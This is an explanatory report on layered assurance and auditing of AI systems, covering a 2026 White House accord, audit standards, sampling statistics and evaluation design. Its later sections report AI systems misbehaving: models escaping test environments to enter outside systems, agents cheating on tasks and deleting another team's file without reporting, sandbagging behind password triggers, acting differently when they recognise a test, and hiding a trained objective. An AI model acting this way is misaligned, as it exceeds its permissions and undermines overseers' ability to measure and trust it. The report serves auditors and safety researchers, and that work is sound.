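# Layered assurance for AI systems and the training of the auditors who verify it

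## What is an assurance stack for AI systems, and what are its layers?

Layered assurance gives people outside a company grounds to believe what the company says about its AI systems. It works through a series of checks, each covering the one before. Technical controls limit and monitor what a model does, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor examines both, a board committee receives the reports, and another body oversees the auditors. The arrangement comes from finance, where shareholders cannot inspect the books themselves, so they rely on outside accountants. Borrowers, job applicants and governments are in a similar position with AI. They cannot see a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), its training data or the records of its use, and the company vouching for the model benefits from a favourable assessment.

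In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to four such layers, and in December they agreed on dates for putting the first pieces in place. The accord is short and leaves much unspecified. Knowing what auditors mean by assurance makes the gaps easier to see.

### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

Assurance is an independent party's reasoned conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a stated claim meets stated criteria. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants and claims that the model does not disadvantage women. Auditing that claim requires a criterion, because without one, two honest people could look at the same numbers and disagree. Since 1978, US employment regulators have used the rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. If the model passes 30%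 of men and 21% of women, the claim fails by this criterion because the women's rate is only 70% of the men's.

The evidence in this case would be the full log of applicants and outcomes, and proof that nobody removed records from it. The independent party is someone who neither built the tool nor gains from its sale. The conclusion is a written statement that a reader can hold the auditor accountable for.

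The audit's conclusion also covers only the claim that was tested. The employer's auditor has learned nothing about older applicants, or about whether the ranking picks good workers, and a company that chooses its own claims can choose ones it will pass. For frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, the claims that outsiders care about most, such as "this model will not help anyone make a biological weapon", also have no accepted pass mark like the four-fifths rule.

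People use the words audit, evaluation, inspection and certification loosely, often for the same work. An evaluation measures something but doesn't judge whether a claim holds. For example, a specialist might put 500 virology questions to a model and report that it answered 62% correctly. An auditor starts with a claim, gathers evidence (perhaps including someone else's evaluation), compares it with the criteria and reports whether the claim holds. An inspector examines a particular item, such as one data centre or one release of a model, against a set of requirements, usually at a single moment. Certification is a formal statement, normally with an expiry date, that a product, person or management system met a published standard. The certifying body bases it on an audit or a test.

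In practice, labels do not always follow these distinctions. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. But the city set no ratio that a tool must reach, so the auditor has no standard for passing or failing it, and the result is an evaluation in the accountants' sense. Certificates can cause confusion too. A company may hold one for its management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to run its AI work, and still release a model that no outsider has tested.

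### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) to give conclusions about things other than past financial statements, such as sustainability reports, privacy practices and statements of compliance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes auditing rules for much of the world's accounting profession, last revised the standard in full in 2013. It contains nothing specific to AI, which is part of its appeal, because a large profession already knows its vocabulary.

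An engagement under ISAE 3000 has three parties: the company responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users who will rely on the result. The criteria the practitioner applies must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. This last condition matters in AI because if an auditor tests a developer against a confidential internal policy and reports a pass, the public cannot know what requirements the developer met.

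The practitioner then provides one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and words the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the controls operated effectively in all material respects." ("Material" means large enough to change a reader's decision.) For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and words the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the controls did not operate effectively." The negative conclusion is much weaker, because an auditor who examines less is less likely to notice problems, but a hurried reader can easily miss the difference.

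ISAE 3000 attaches no percentages to either strength of assurance, but a sampling example illustrates the gap. Suppose a developer claims that its staff review every alert from its misuse monitor within a day. An auditor draws 59 alerts at random and finds that all were reviewed on time. If 5% of all alerts were late, the chance of drawing 59 on-time alerts would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of alerts were late. If the sample were 10 alerts, all on time, the auditor could state with the same confidence only that fewer than about 26% were late. An auditor giving limited assurance may draw no such sample and may rely mostly on questions to staff and a look at the totals.

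The arithmetic holds only if the log contains every alert and the thing under examination stays the same whether or not an auditor is looking. Invoices do stay the same, but some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness.

ISAE 3000 also requires an auditor who cannot get enough evidence to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. The wording of the report should therefore count against a company that restricts what its auditor sees, provided that the auditor follows the standard and somebody outside the company reads the report.

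### Three kinds of access to a model

What an auditor can find out about a model depends heavily on how much access the company gives. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as a description of the training data, the company's hidden instructions to the model, or a version of the model without its usual safeguards. With white-box access, the auditor can work directly with the model's weights and internal workings.

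For example, an auditor with black-box access to a lender's credit model can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the postcode and see whether the decision changes. If the auditor also has the list of variables and a description of the training data, they may notice that the model relies on a variable that closely tracks ethnicity, and can design the applications to test it. With access to the model itself, the auditor can measure how much each variable affected each score, then retrain the model without the suspect variable and compare the results.

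The gap between black-box and white-box access is wider for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can try every input. If an evaluator spends two weeks trying to extract dangerous instructions through the public interface and fails, this shows only that those attempts failed. With access to the weights, the evaluator can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and find out whether it already had the dangerous knowledge.

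These terms describe access to the model, which is separate from access to the company. An auditor could have the weights and still not know whether the security team ignores its alarms. To learn that, the auditor needs incident records, interviews with staff and minutes of the meetings where executives decided to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outside audits of frontier developers should work, calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information" about both the model and the company. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends that audits cover the products a company sells, the models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

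Events in 2026 support that wider scope. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. It adds that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. These incidents all happened during testing, so an auditor who examined only the finished products would have missed them.

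### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is the administration's new name for AI, not the researchers' term for a system that far exceeds human ability. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

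Four of the companies signed through their chief executives, as Mascellino reports: Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company, and Elon Musk for xAI. What they signed runs to two pages, one of them for the signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire story that follows the document closely, gives its heading as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and sets out the four layers that each company undertook to build:

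1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

2. An internal team with the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company remedies any problems.

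3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.

4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

The internal team and the external auditor both check whether the controls work "as intended", which means as the company intended. Neither has the explicit task of judging whether what the company intended is enough. If a developer designs a monitor to catch half of all hacking attempts, and it does catch half, an honest auditor could report that the developer's controls operate as intended.

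This is a real gap, but a common one. Much ordinary assurance work on company controls starts from objectives that management wrote, and the auditor's report is still useful to a reader who can see those objectives. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices as models improve, so they could end up with common criteria instead of six private sets. It is unclear whether they will publish those criteria. The accord's stated purpose is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes the public an intended user in the terms of ISAE 3000. But the reports in the four layers go to a board committee, and none of the layers includes a duty to show them to anyone else.

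The text also allows an "auditor or evaluator", two jobs that are distinct in the accountants' vocabulary, and does not specify what qualifications either must have.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, so companies break no law by staying out or falling short of its terms. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the accord as formal industry self-regulation and that sentence as leaving room for a tougher federal regime. Those closest to the accord disagreed on how much it settles. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility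 for safety.

The September text contained no dates. These were set on 3 December, when company representatives met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. (The list of companies now had SpaceX where the accord had xAI.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the resulting commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

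Under these dates, each company must, oddly, hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check against. Hiring early could let the auditor point out when a draft standard is too vague to test, but an auditor who helps to write the standards risks having to judge them later. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December for a narrow piece of work that starts later.

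The wording also changed slightly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report that quotes the White House statement, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". In the September text, the controls did the monitoring and the auditor assessed whether it worked. If an outside firm does the monitoring itself, it becomes part of the controls, and another party would need to audit it. The change may only be loose drafting in a press statement. The companies' contracts with their auditors will show which version they meant.

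### Two meanings of "layer"

The accord's layers are groups of people. They answer the question of who checks, and in this they resemble an older scheme, the three lines model, which banks and other large companies have used for years and which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, promotes. The first line is the staff who make and run the product and who own its risks. The second is made up of specialists in risk and compliance, who set limits, give advice and challenge the first line. Internal audit forms the third line: it examines the work of both and reports to the board. External auditors and regulators stand outside the company and so outside the lines. (Until 2020 the institute spoke of three lines "of defence", and many people still do.)

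At a frontier developer, the first line would be the researchers and engineers who train the models and run the monitoring. The second would be the people who write the company's risk thresholds and check releases against them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends adding a third line, internal audit, which it defines as a function that provides independent assurance over a company's governance, risk management and internal controls by reporting directly to the board. It argues that internal audit would complement outside evaluations and give boards and regulators a view of the whole system of controls.

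The accord has one internal team where this older model has two. That team must check that controls operate and ensure that the company fixes what is wrong. A risk manager can follow up on a repair until it is complete, but an internal auditor who takes charge of the repair will be auditing their own work the next time. The accord's fourth layer does refer to internal auditors, so the drafters may have had the third line in mind. As written, a company could satisfy that layer with a risk team that answers to the chief executive, an internal audit department that answers to the board, or both.

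A direct line to independent directors lets a safety team pursue a warning that executives have dismissed, which it can't do if it can report only to those executives. On the day of the signing, Basu relates, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Other writers use "layer" to mean the thing being audited. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) divides the work into three kinds of audit. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the model developer's lines of accountability, quality management and procedures for deciding on a release. In a model audit, the auditor tests the model after training and before release for properties such as robustness and truthfulness. In an application audit, the auditor examines a product built on the model, including its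 effects on users over time.

Mökander and colleagues divide the work this way because language models are so general. The developer cannot foresee every use that customers will find, and the customers cannot see how the developer trained the model. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to summarise loan applications for its credit officers. A governance audit might show that the developer has a sound process for approving releases, and a model audit might show that, across a broad set of tests, the model writes no worse about people with foreign names. But auditors would have to examine the bank's own tool to discover that the bank's instructions lead the model to dwell on gaps in employment, and that the officers then refuse loans to more carers. Mökander and colleagues want each audit to inform the others, so that auditors who find a problem in an application go back to examine the model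 and the developer's procedures.

Resaro, a Singapore-based company that sells testing and assurance for AI, uses a similar division into management system, technology and impact. It gains if customers believe they have three things to check and need help with each, but its scheme is close to the academic one. The most visible difference is that Resaro gives impact on people its own heading, while Mökander and colleagues treat it within the audit of applications.

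The two meanings are independent, so any of the checkers might examine any of the objects. The number of layers alone therefore doesn't show what has been checked. Four bodies might all examine the same set of controls while nobody tests the product that a lender or an employer uses. The accord comes fairly close to this pattern. Its internal team and its auditor check a developer's controls, monitoring and detection, which covers parts of a governance audit and parts of a model audit. The companies that build on the developers' models did not sign it.

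### The five layers of the stack

An assurance stack is the ordered set of layers that produce and check claims about an AI system, from the technical controls up to the oversight of the auditors. As in the accord, each layer is defined by who does the checking. Four of the five layers come from the accord. The fifth is oversight of the auditors' own work, which no one in the accord examines. US financial auditing had a similar gap until 2002, when Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

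| Layer | Claim to check | Evidence it leaves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | The safeguards and monitors prevent or detect particular failures | Monitoring logs, alerts, incident records, test results, records of changes to settings | Internal team, external auditor, outside evaluators |
| Internal team | Staff who do not run the controls tested them, reported what they found and followed up the repairs | Test plans, working papers, dated lists of open problems, reports to the board | External auditor, board committee |
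| External auditor | The company's claims meet the stated criteria, with limited or reasonable assurance | The signed report, working papers, a contract that shows scope and access | Board committee, the body that oversees auditors, the public if the company publishes the report |
| Board committee | Independent directors received the reports and made management act on them | Minutes, the reports themselves, decisions and their follow-up | External auditor in part; regulators and courts where they have the power to demand records |
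| Oversight of auditors | The auditors are competent and impartial, and their work meets professional standards | Decisions on accreditation (formal recognition that an auditor is competent), inspection reports, disciplinary records | Legislatures, other oversight bodies, the public |

The controls leave the richest evidence, and more people can test them than any other layer. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body that frontier developers founded, lists internal safety teams, external red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses), access programmes for researchers, rewards for members of the public who report flaws, and exercises that set attackers against defenders. It also reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to document their assessments in a structured way, borrowing from the safety case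 (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Others try to estimate how much risk remains after accounting for each control, the controls in combination, and the security of the surrounding infrastructure. Unlike a set of test logs, a structured argument lets an auditor challenge its weakest step.

At the higher layers of the stack, there is less evidence, and it consists mostly of documents. Minutes can show that a committee met and had a report in front of it, but they are poor evidence that the directors understood the report or would have held back a profitable release because of it. Fewer people are able to check these layers, and some of them need legal powers that a voluntary accord does not give them.

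The upper layers also get most of their information from the lower ones, so without independent checks, all five can end up relying on the same observation. If engineers leave an incident out of the log, the internal team will probably miss it, the external auditor may sample from the same incomplete log, and the board committee will receive reassuring reports from both. An auditor can guard against this by testing the controls directly, or by comparing the log with records the engineers do not keep, such as bills from a cloud provider or complaints from outside.

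For companies that use AI without building it, the stack is usually spread across several organisations. A large bank may already have most of it: risk staff, internal auditors, a board committee and a supervisor with legal powers, all of whom are used to examining the statistical models behind its lending. A firm with forty employees that licenses a hiring tool probably has none. The controls belong to the vendor, or to the frontier developer whose model the vendor licenses, and the firm's only evidence may be a summary of an audit that the vendor commissioned. The firm has to ask the vendor which claim the auditor examined, against which criteria, and whether the audit covered the tool as the firm has set it up.

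## How can an outsider test what a model does?

An outsider can examine a model more directly than any other part of the stack, since anyone with access can give it thousands of tasks and record what happens. Drawing a conclusion about a claim takes more care, because the evaluator has to define the claim as something that can be counted, choose tasks, get the model to show its full ability, run and grade the tasks, state how uncertain the result is, and confirm that the tested model is the one people use. A mistake at any step can make the result worthless, even if it looks clean.

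### Turning a claim into a number

A developer might claim that its coding agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as writing text, stays within the limits that users set. Before testing this claim, an evaluator has to settle what counts as a breach, which users and tasks the claim covers, and what rate of breaches would be too high. A testable version might be that the agent takes a forbidden action in fewer than 1% of ordinary coding sessions by paying customers.

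A failure rate also depends on the unit it is measured in. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in 10,000 actions and a session contains 200 actions, about 2% of sessions will include a breach. A developer could truthfully publish the per-action rate of 0.01%, which sounds very safe.

Claims that a model *does not* do something need a different kind of test from claims that it *cannot*, and a model can pass one kind and fail the other. To check that an agent does not delete files without permission, an evaluator gives it ordinary work without encouraging or discouraging deletion. To check that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the evaluator tries as hard as possible to get that help, because someone with bad intentions would.

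Companies that only use AI usually make "does not" claims, which are easier to test. For example, a bank might claim that its chat assistant does not misquote mortgage fees. An outside reviewer could check this by comparing a sample of conversations with the bank's price list, without seeing the underlying model.

### Choosing the tasks

The best tasks are a random sample of the situations that the claim covers. The bank can draw them from last month's conversations. An unreleased model has no such history, so evaluators write the tasks themselves or have another model write them. Using a model is cheaper but gives a narrower set. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared human-written and model-written queries in a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The human queries were far more varied, even among direct questions alone. People also adapted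 to the setting. For instance, they were much less likely to ask outright in dating conversations, presumably because a real match might take offence.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish their tasks. Published tasks tend to end up in training data, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Keeping tasks private avoids this, but then readers cannot judge whether the tasks were fair. One compromise is to publish the grading criteria and some retired tasks, and let whoever oversees the evaluator inspect the rest.

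The company under test should not choose the tasks, although its engineers probably know best where the model is weak. A sensible evaluator will ask them about weak points and then write the tasks independently.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's failure at a task is evidence that it cannot do the task only if the evaluator made a serious attempt to get it to succeed. This work, which researchers call elicitation, includes writing better instructions, supplying suitable tools, allowing more time for reasoning, repeating attempts and sometimes training the model further. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single trial, but an attacker who can recognise a success would be willing to make 50 attempts, which gives a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

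A model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether evaluators could detect it. A red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing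 a coin for each model.

In the same experiment, the researchers trained each sandbagging model on just one correct answer from the test, and every one returned to full performance. Some of the normal models also improved, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging, but an evaluator who only needs to know what the model can do does not need that proof.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real models. A password is an artificial trigger, and Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance arising from a model's own goals may be harder to undo. The tasks also had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the same work, points out that outside testers are not always allowed to train a model, and that methods using only its outputs were largely ineffective. A report that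 a model "could not" do something should therefore state whether the evaluator was able to train the model.

### Running and grading

A test of an agent can produce thousands of transcripts, each recording a long series of actions. People can't read them all, so evaluators usually have another model grade them first, and someone then has to check that model's grades.

The AI Security Institute took this approach in its 2026 work on models that cheat in evaluations. It defined cheating as going outside the scope of the task or taking an action the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor reviewed the full sequence of each model's reasoning and actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute presents its rates as lower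 bounds. An evaluator with a good estimate of the misses can correct for them. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 4% implies a true rate of 5%.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing outside tests of agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

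Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Under the AI Security Institute's narrower definition, that might count as cheating only if the rules had put the file off limits. The two organisations' rates are therefore not comparable, although both might appear in a headline as "cheating".

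### What a clean test proves

Evaluators often want to report that they found no failures at all. How much this proves depends on the number of trials.

Suppose that an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and every one passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* rises, a clean run becomes less likely. By convention, the evaluator finds the value of *p* at which its probability falls to 5%:

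(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, since if the true rate were above 1%, 300 trials would all pass less than one time in twenty.

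For a service with a million sessions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. There may be far fewer, or none, but 300 clean trials can't rule that number out. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the service would fail about 100 times a day, and an evaluator running 300 trials would still have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean trials. That may be feasible for a chatbot's short answers, but hardly for agents that work for hours on each task. When a single failure could be catastrophic, clean trials alone don't give enough confidence, so the auditor also needs evidence about what the model can do and what would stop it.

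Financial auditors already use this formula in attribute sampling, where they check whether each item in a sample has a required attribute, such as a manager's approval on a payment. They decide the highest rate of exceptions they can tolerate, then solve the equation for *n*. For a tolerable rate of 5%, *n* is ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95, or 58.4, which is why the sample of misuse alerts in the earlier example contained 59. If one exception turns up, the auditor needs a sample of 93 to support the same conclusion. Similarly, one failure in 300 model trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. An accountant who moves into AI work will know this arithmetic but will have less experience judging whether a set of model trials meets the formula's conditions.

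### When the formula breaks

The trials have to be independent. If an evaluator writes 30 prompts and words each one ten ways, the 300 trials aren't independent, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the other nine. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. If all ten wordings always give the same result, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials and a bound of nearly 10%.

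Gray Swan's cheating rates have this weakness. Faisal reports that the company repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Repeats are useful because agents do not act identically each time, but they add little information about scenarios that nobody wrote. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, close to the figure for Claude Fable 5.2. A single awkward scenario could account for most of the gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a different set of 25 scenarios might reverse their order. The gap between those two models and those that cheated in more than half their runs is far too large to explain this way.

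The trials also have to come from the population that the claim covers. If 2% of a bank's customers write to its assistant in Polish, and the assistant misquotes fees only in Polish, an evaluator who tests only in English won't find the problem, however many trials they run. Their bound is correct for English conversations, but they would be wrong to apply it to all customers.

A grader that misses some failures has the same effect as running fewer trials. If it catches 80% of them, 300 clean trials count as 240, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 1.25%.

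### Is it the same model?

A developer can change a product overnight in ways that customers do not see, by installing new weights, rewriting the hidden instructions or adjusting a filter. An evaluator's report may then describe a model that is no longer in use.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a version of a model that differs from the one the public uses. For AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), staff disabled the models' cyber safeguards before testing whether the models could break into a realistic company network. The report states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cyber evaluations run before the model's release, with its blocking classifiers off, to measure what it would attempt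 if nothing intervened. It attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Testing without safeguards is the right design for a claim about the model, but a claim about the product requires a test with its safeguards in use.

An evaluator with access to the weights can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. A match shows that the files are identical, but the evaluator also needs records of how the service directs its traffic to check that customers' requests go to that file. An evaluator without access to the weights can repeat a random part of the test on the public service, from an ordinary customer account, and see whether the results agree. This will catch a large change but may miss a small one.

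An employer that licenses a hiring tool has the same problem with its vendor. The employer can ask in the contract for notice of every model change, and repeat its test each time. Any test report needs to state the model's version, the test dates, the instructions and tools the model had, and which safeguards were on.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make even a fair sample on the right version misleading. If a model recognises 270 of 300 trials as tests and behaves especially well in those, only the other 30 give evidence about ordinary use, and the evaluator does not know which 30 they are. The bound is then nearly 10% instead of 1%.

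Researchers have worried about this since at least 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations, based on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of deception when it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave what an auditor would call a qualified conclusion, because it could not rule out that the low rates were "at least partially driven by [the model's] evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

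One response is to make tests more like real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge model a test transcript beside a real one and asking which was the test. The judge would be wrong half the time if it couldn't tell them apart. It was wrong 4.6% of the time when the auditing model invented the test material, and 32.8% of the time when the researchers supplied real instructions, tool definitions and code.

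The added realism did not significantly change how often the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. This is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from one model on one kind of task. The method also did little to make more dramatic scenarios convincing. When the test involved a threat to shut the model down, the judge almost always recognized it as a test because the story was implausible. An outsider can use this method only if the company provides real deployment material.

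A model may also respond differently depending on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published the most detailed study of this, *User awareness in frontier models*, in August 2026. Because some coding tools automatically pass the user's email address to the model, the researchers created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Under each identity, they asked Claude models to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline requests.

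On average, Claude treated well-known people in AI slightly differently from ordinary users. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but accounted for eight of the ten largest overall shifts. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

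These shifts are small, and three of the four tasks measured what a model reports or how it grades rather than what it does. The researchers call the behaviour "not obviously harmful" so far. For auditors, the more troubling finding is that most recent models seldom mention the user in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older model, did so in 64% of its reasoning records. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of recognition will therefore find few in most recent models, whether or not the model is responding to the auditor's identity. A better check is to run the same tasks from an auditor's account and from ordinary customers' accounts, then compare the results.

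### Sampling real use or designing tests

Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks test environments cannot be trusted on their own. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), he argues that auditors must find a way to sample the model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples of real interactions are enough, because such sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

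Chiodo's approach avoids two of the formula's weaknesses. It samples real sessions, which come from the right population by definition, and the model cannot recognise a test because there is none. Sampling is the better method for checking the bank's claim about fees, and it is cheap.

Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare and serious failures, and for models not yet in use. If a dangerous situation arises in one session in a million, a random sample of 300 sessions has a 0.03% chance of including it, whereas an evaluator who designs tests can put the model in that situation 300 times before release. Anthropic's researchers search for failures this way by imagining settings where an agent's failure would be harmful, writing them up as simulated deployments, running models through them and reading the transcripts. The frequencies they report are rough estimates of how often the behaviour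 appears in the simulation, and don't measure how often the situation arises in the world.

So the choice depends largely on the claim. Sampling suits claims about how often something happens in a product already in use, and designed tests suit claims about what a model would do in a situation that has seldom or never occurred. Auditors can also combine them by taking real sessions, with users' permission and personal details removed, and replaying them with a new model. Designed tests cover only the situations someone has imagined, while a model that behaves well in a million ordinary sessions may never have had an opportunity to do serious harm.

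### Searching for a fault that nobody has named

Sometimes an auditor has no particular failure in mind and wants to know whether anything is wrong with a model. Such a search has no obvious pass rate, and finding nothing could mean that the model is sound or that the auditor is not very good. An auditing game helps to distinguish between these explanations. One group plants a fault in a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

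Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game at Anthropic in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they have errors that a model can exploit. The researchers trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to keep this objective secret. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Four teams then searched for the cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

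The result supports giving auditors deep access, but it does not show how much white-box access alone helped. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and some of their best leads came from searching that data. Only one team worked without either, and a stronger team might have succeeded with the same access.

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools (which read a model's internal activity) solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search of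 the training data were essential to success, in line with the human result. But the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

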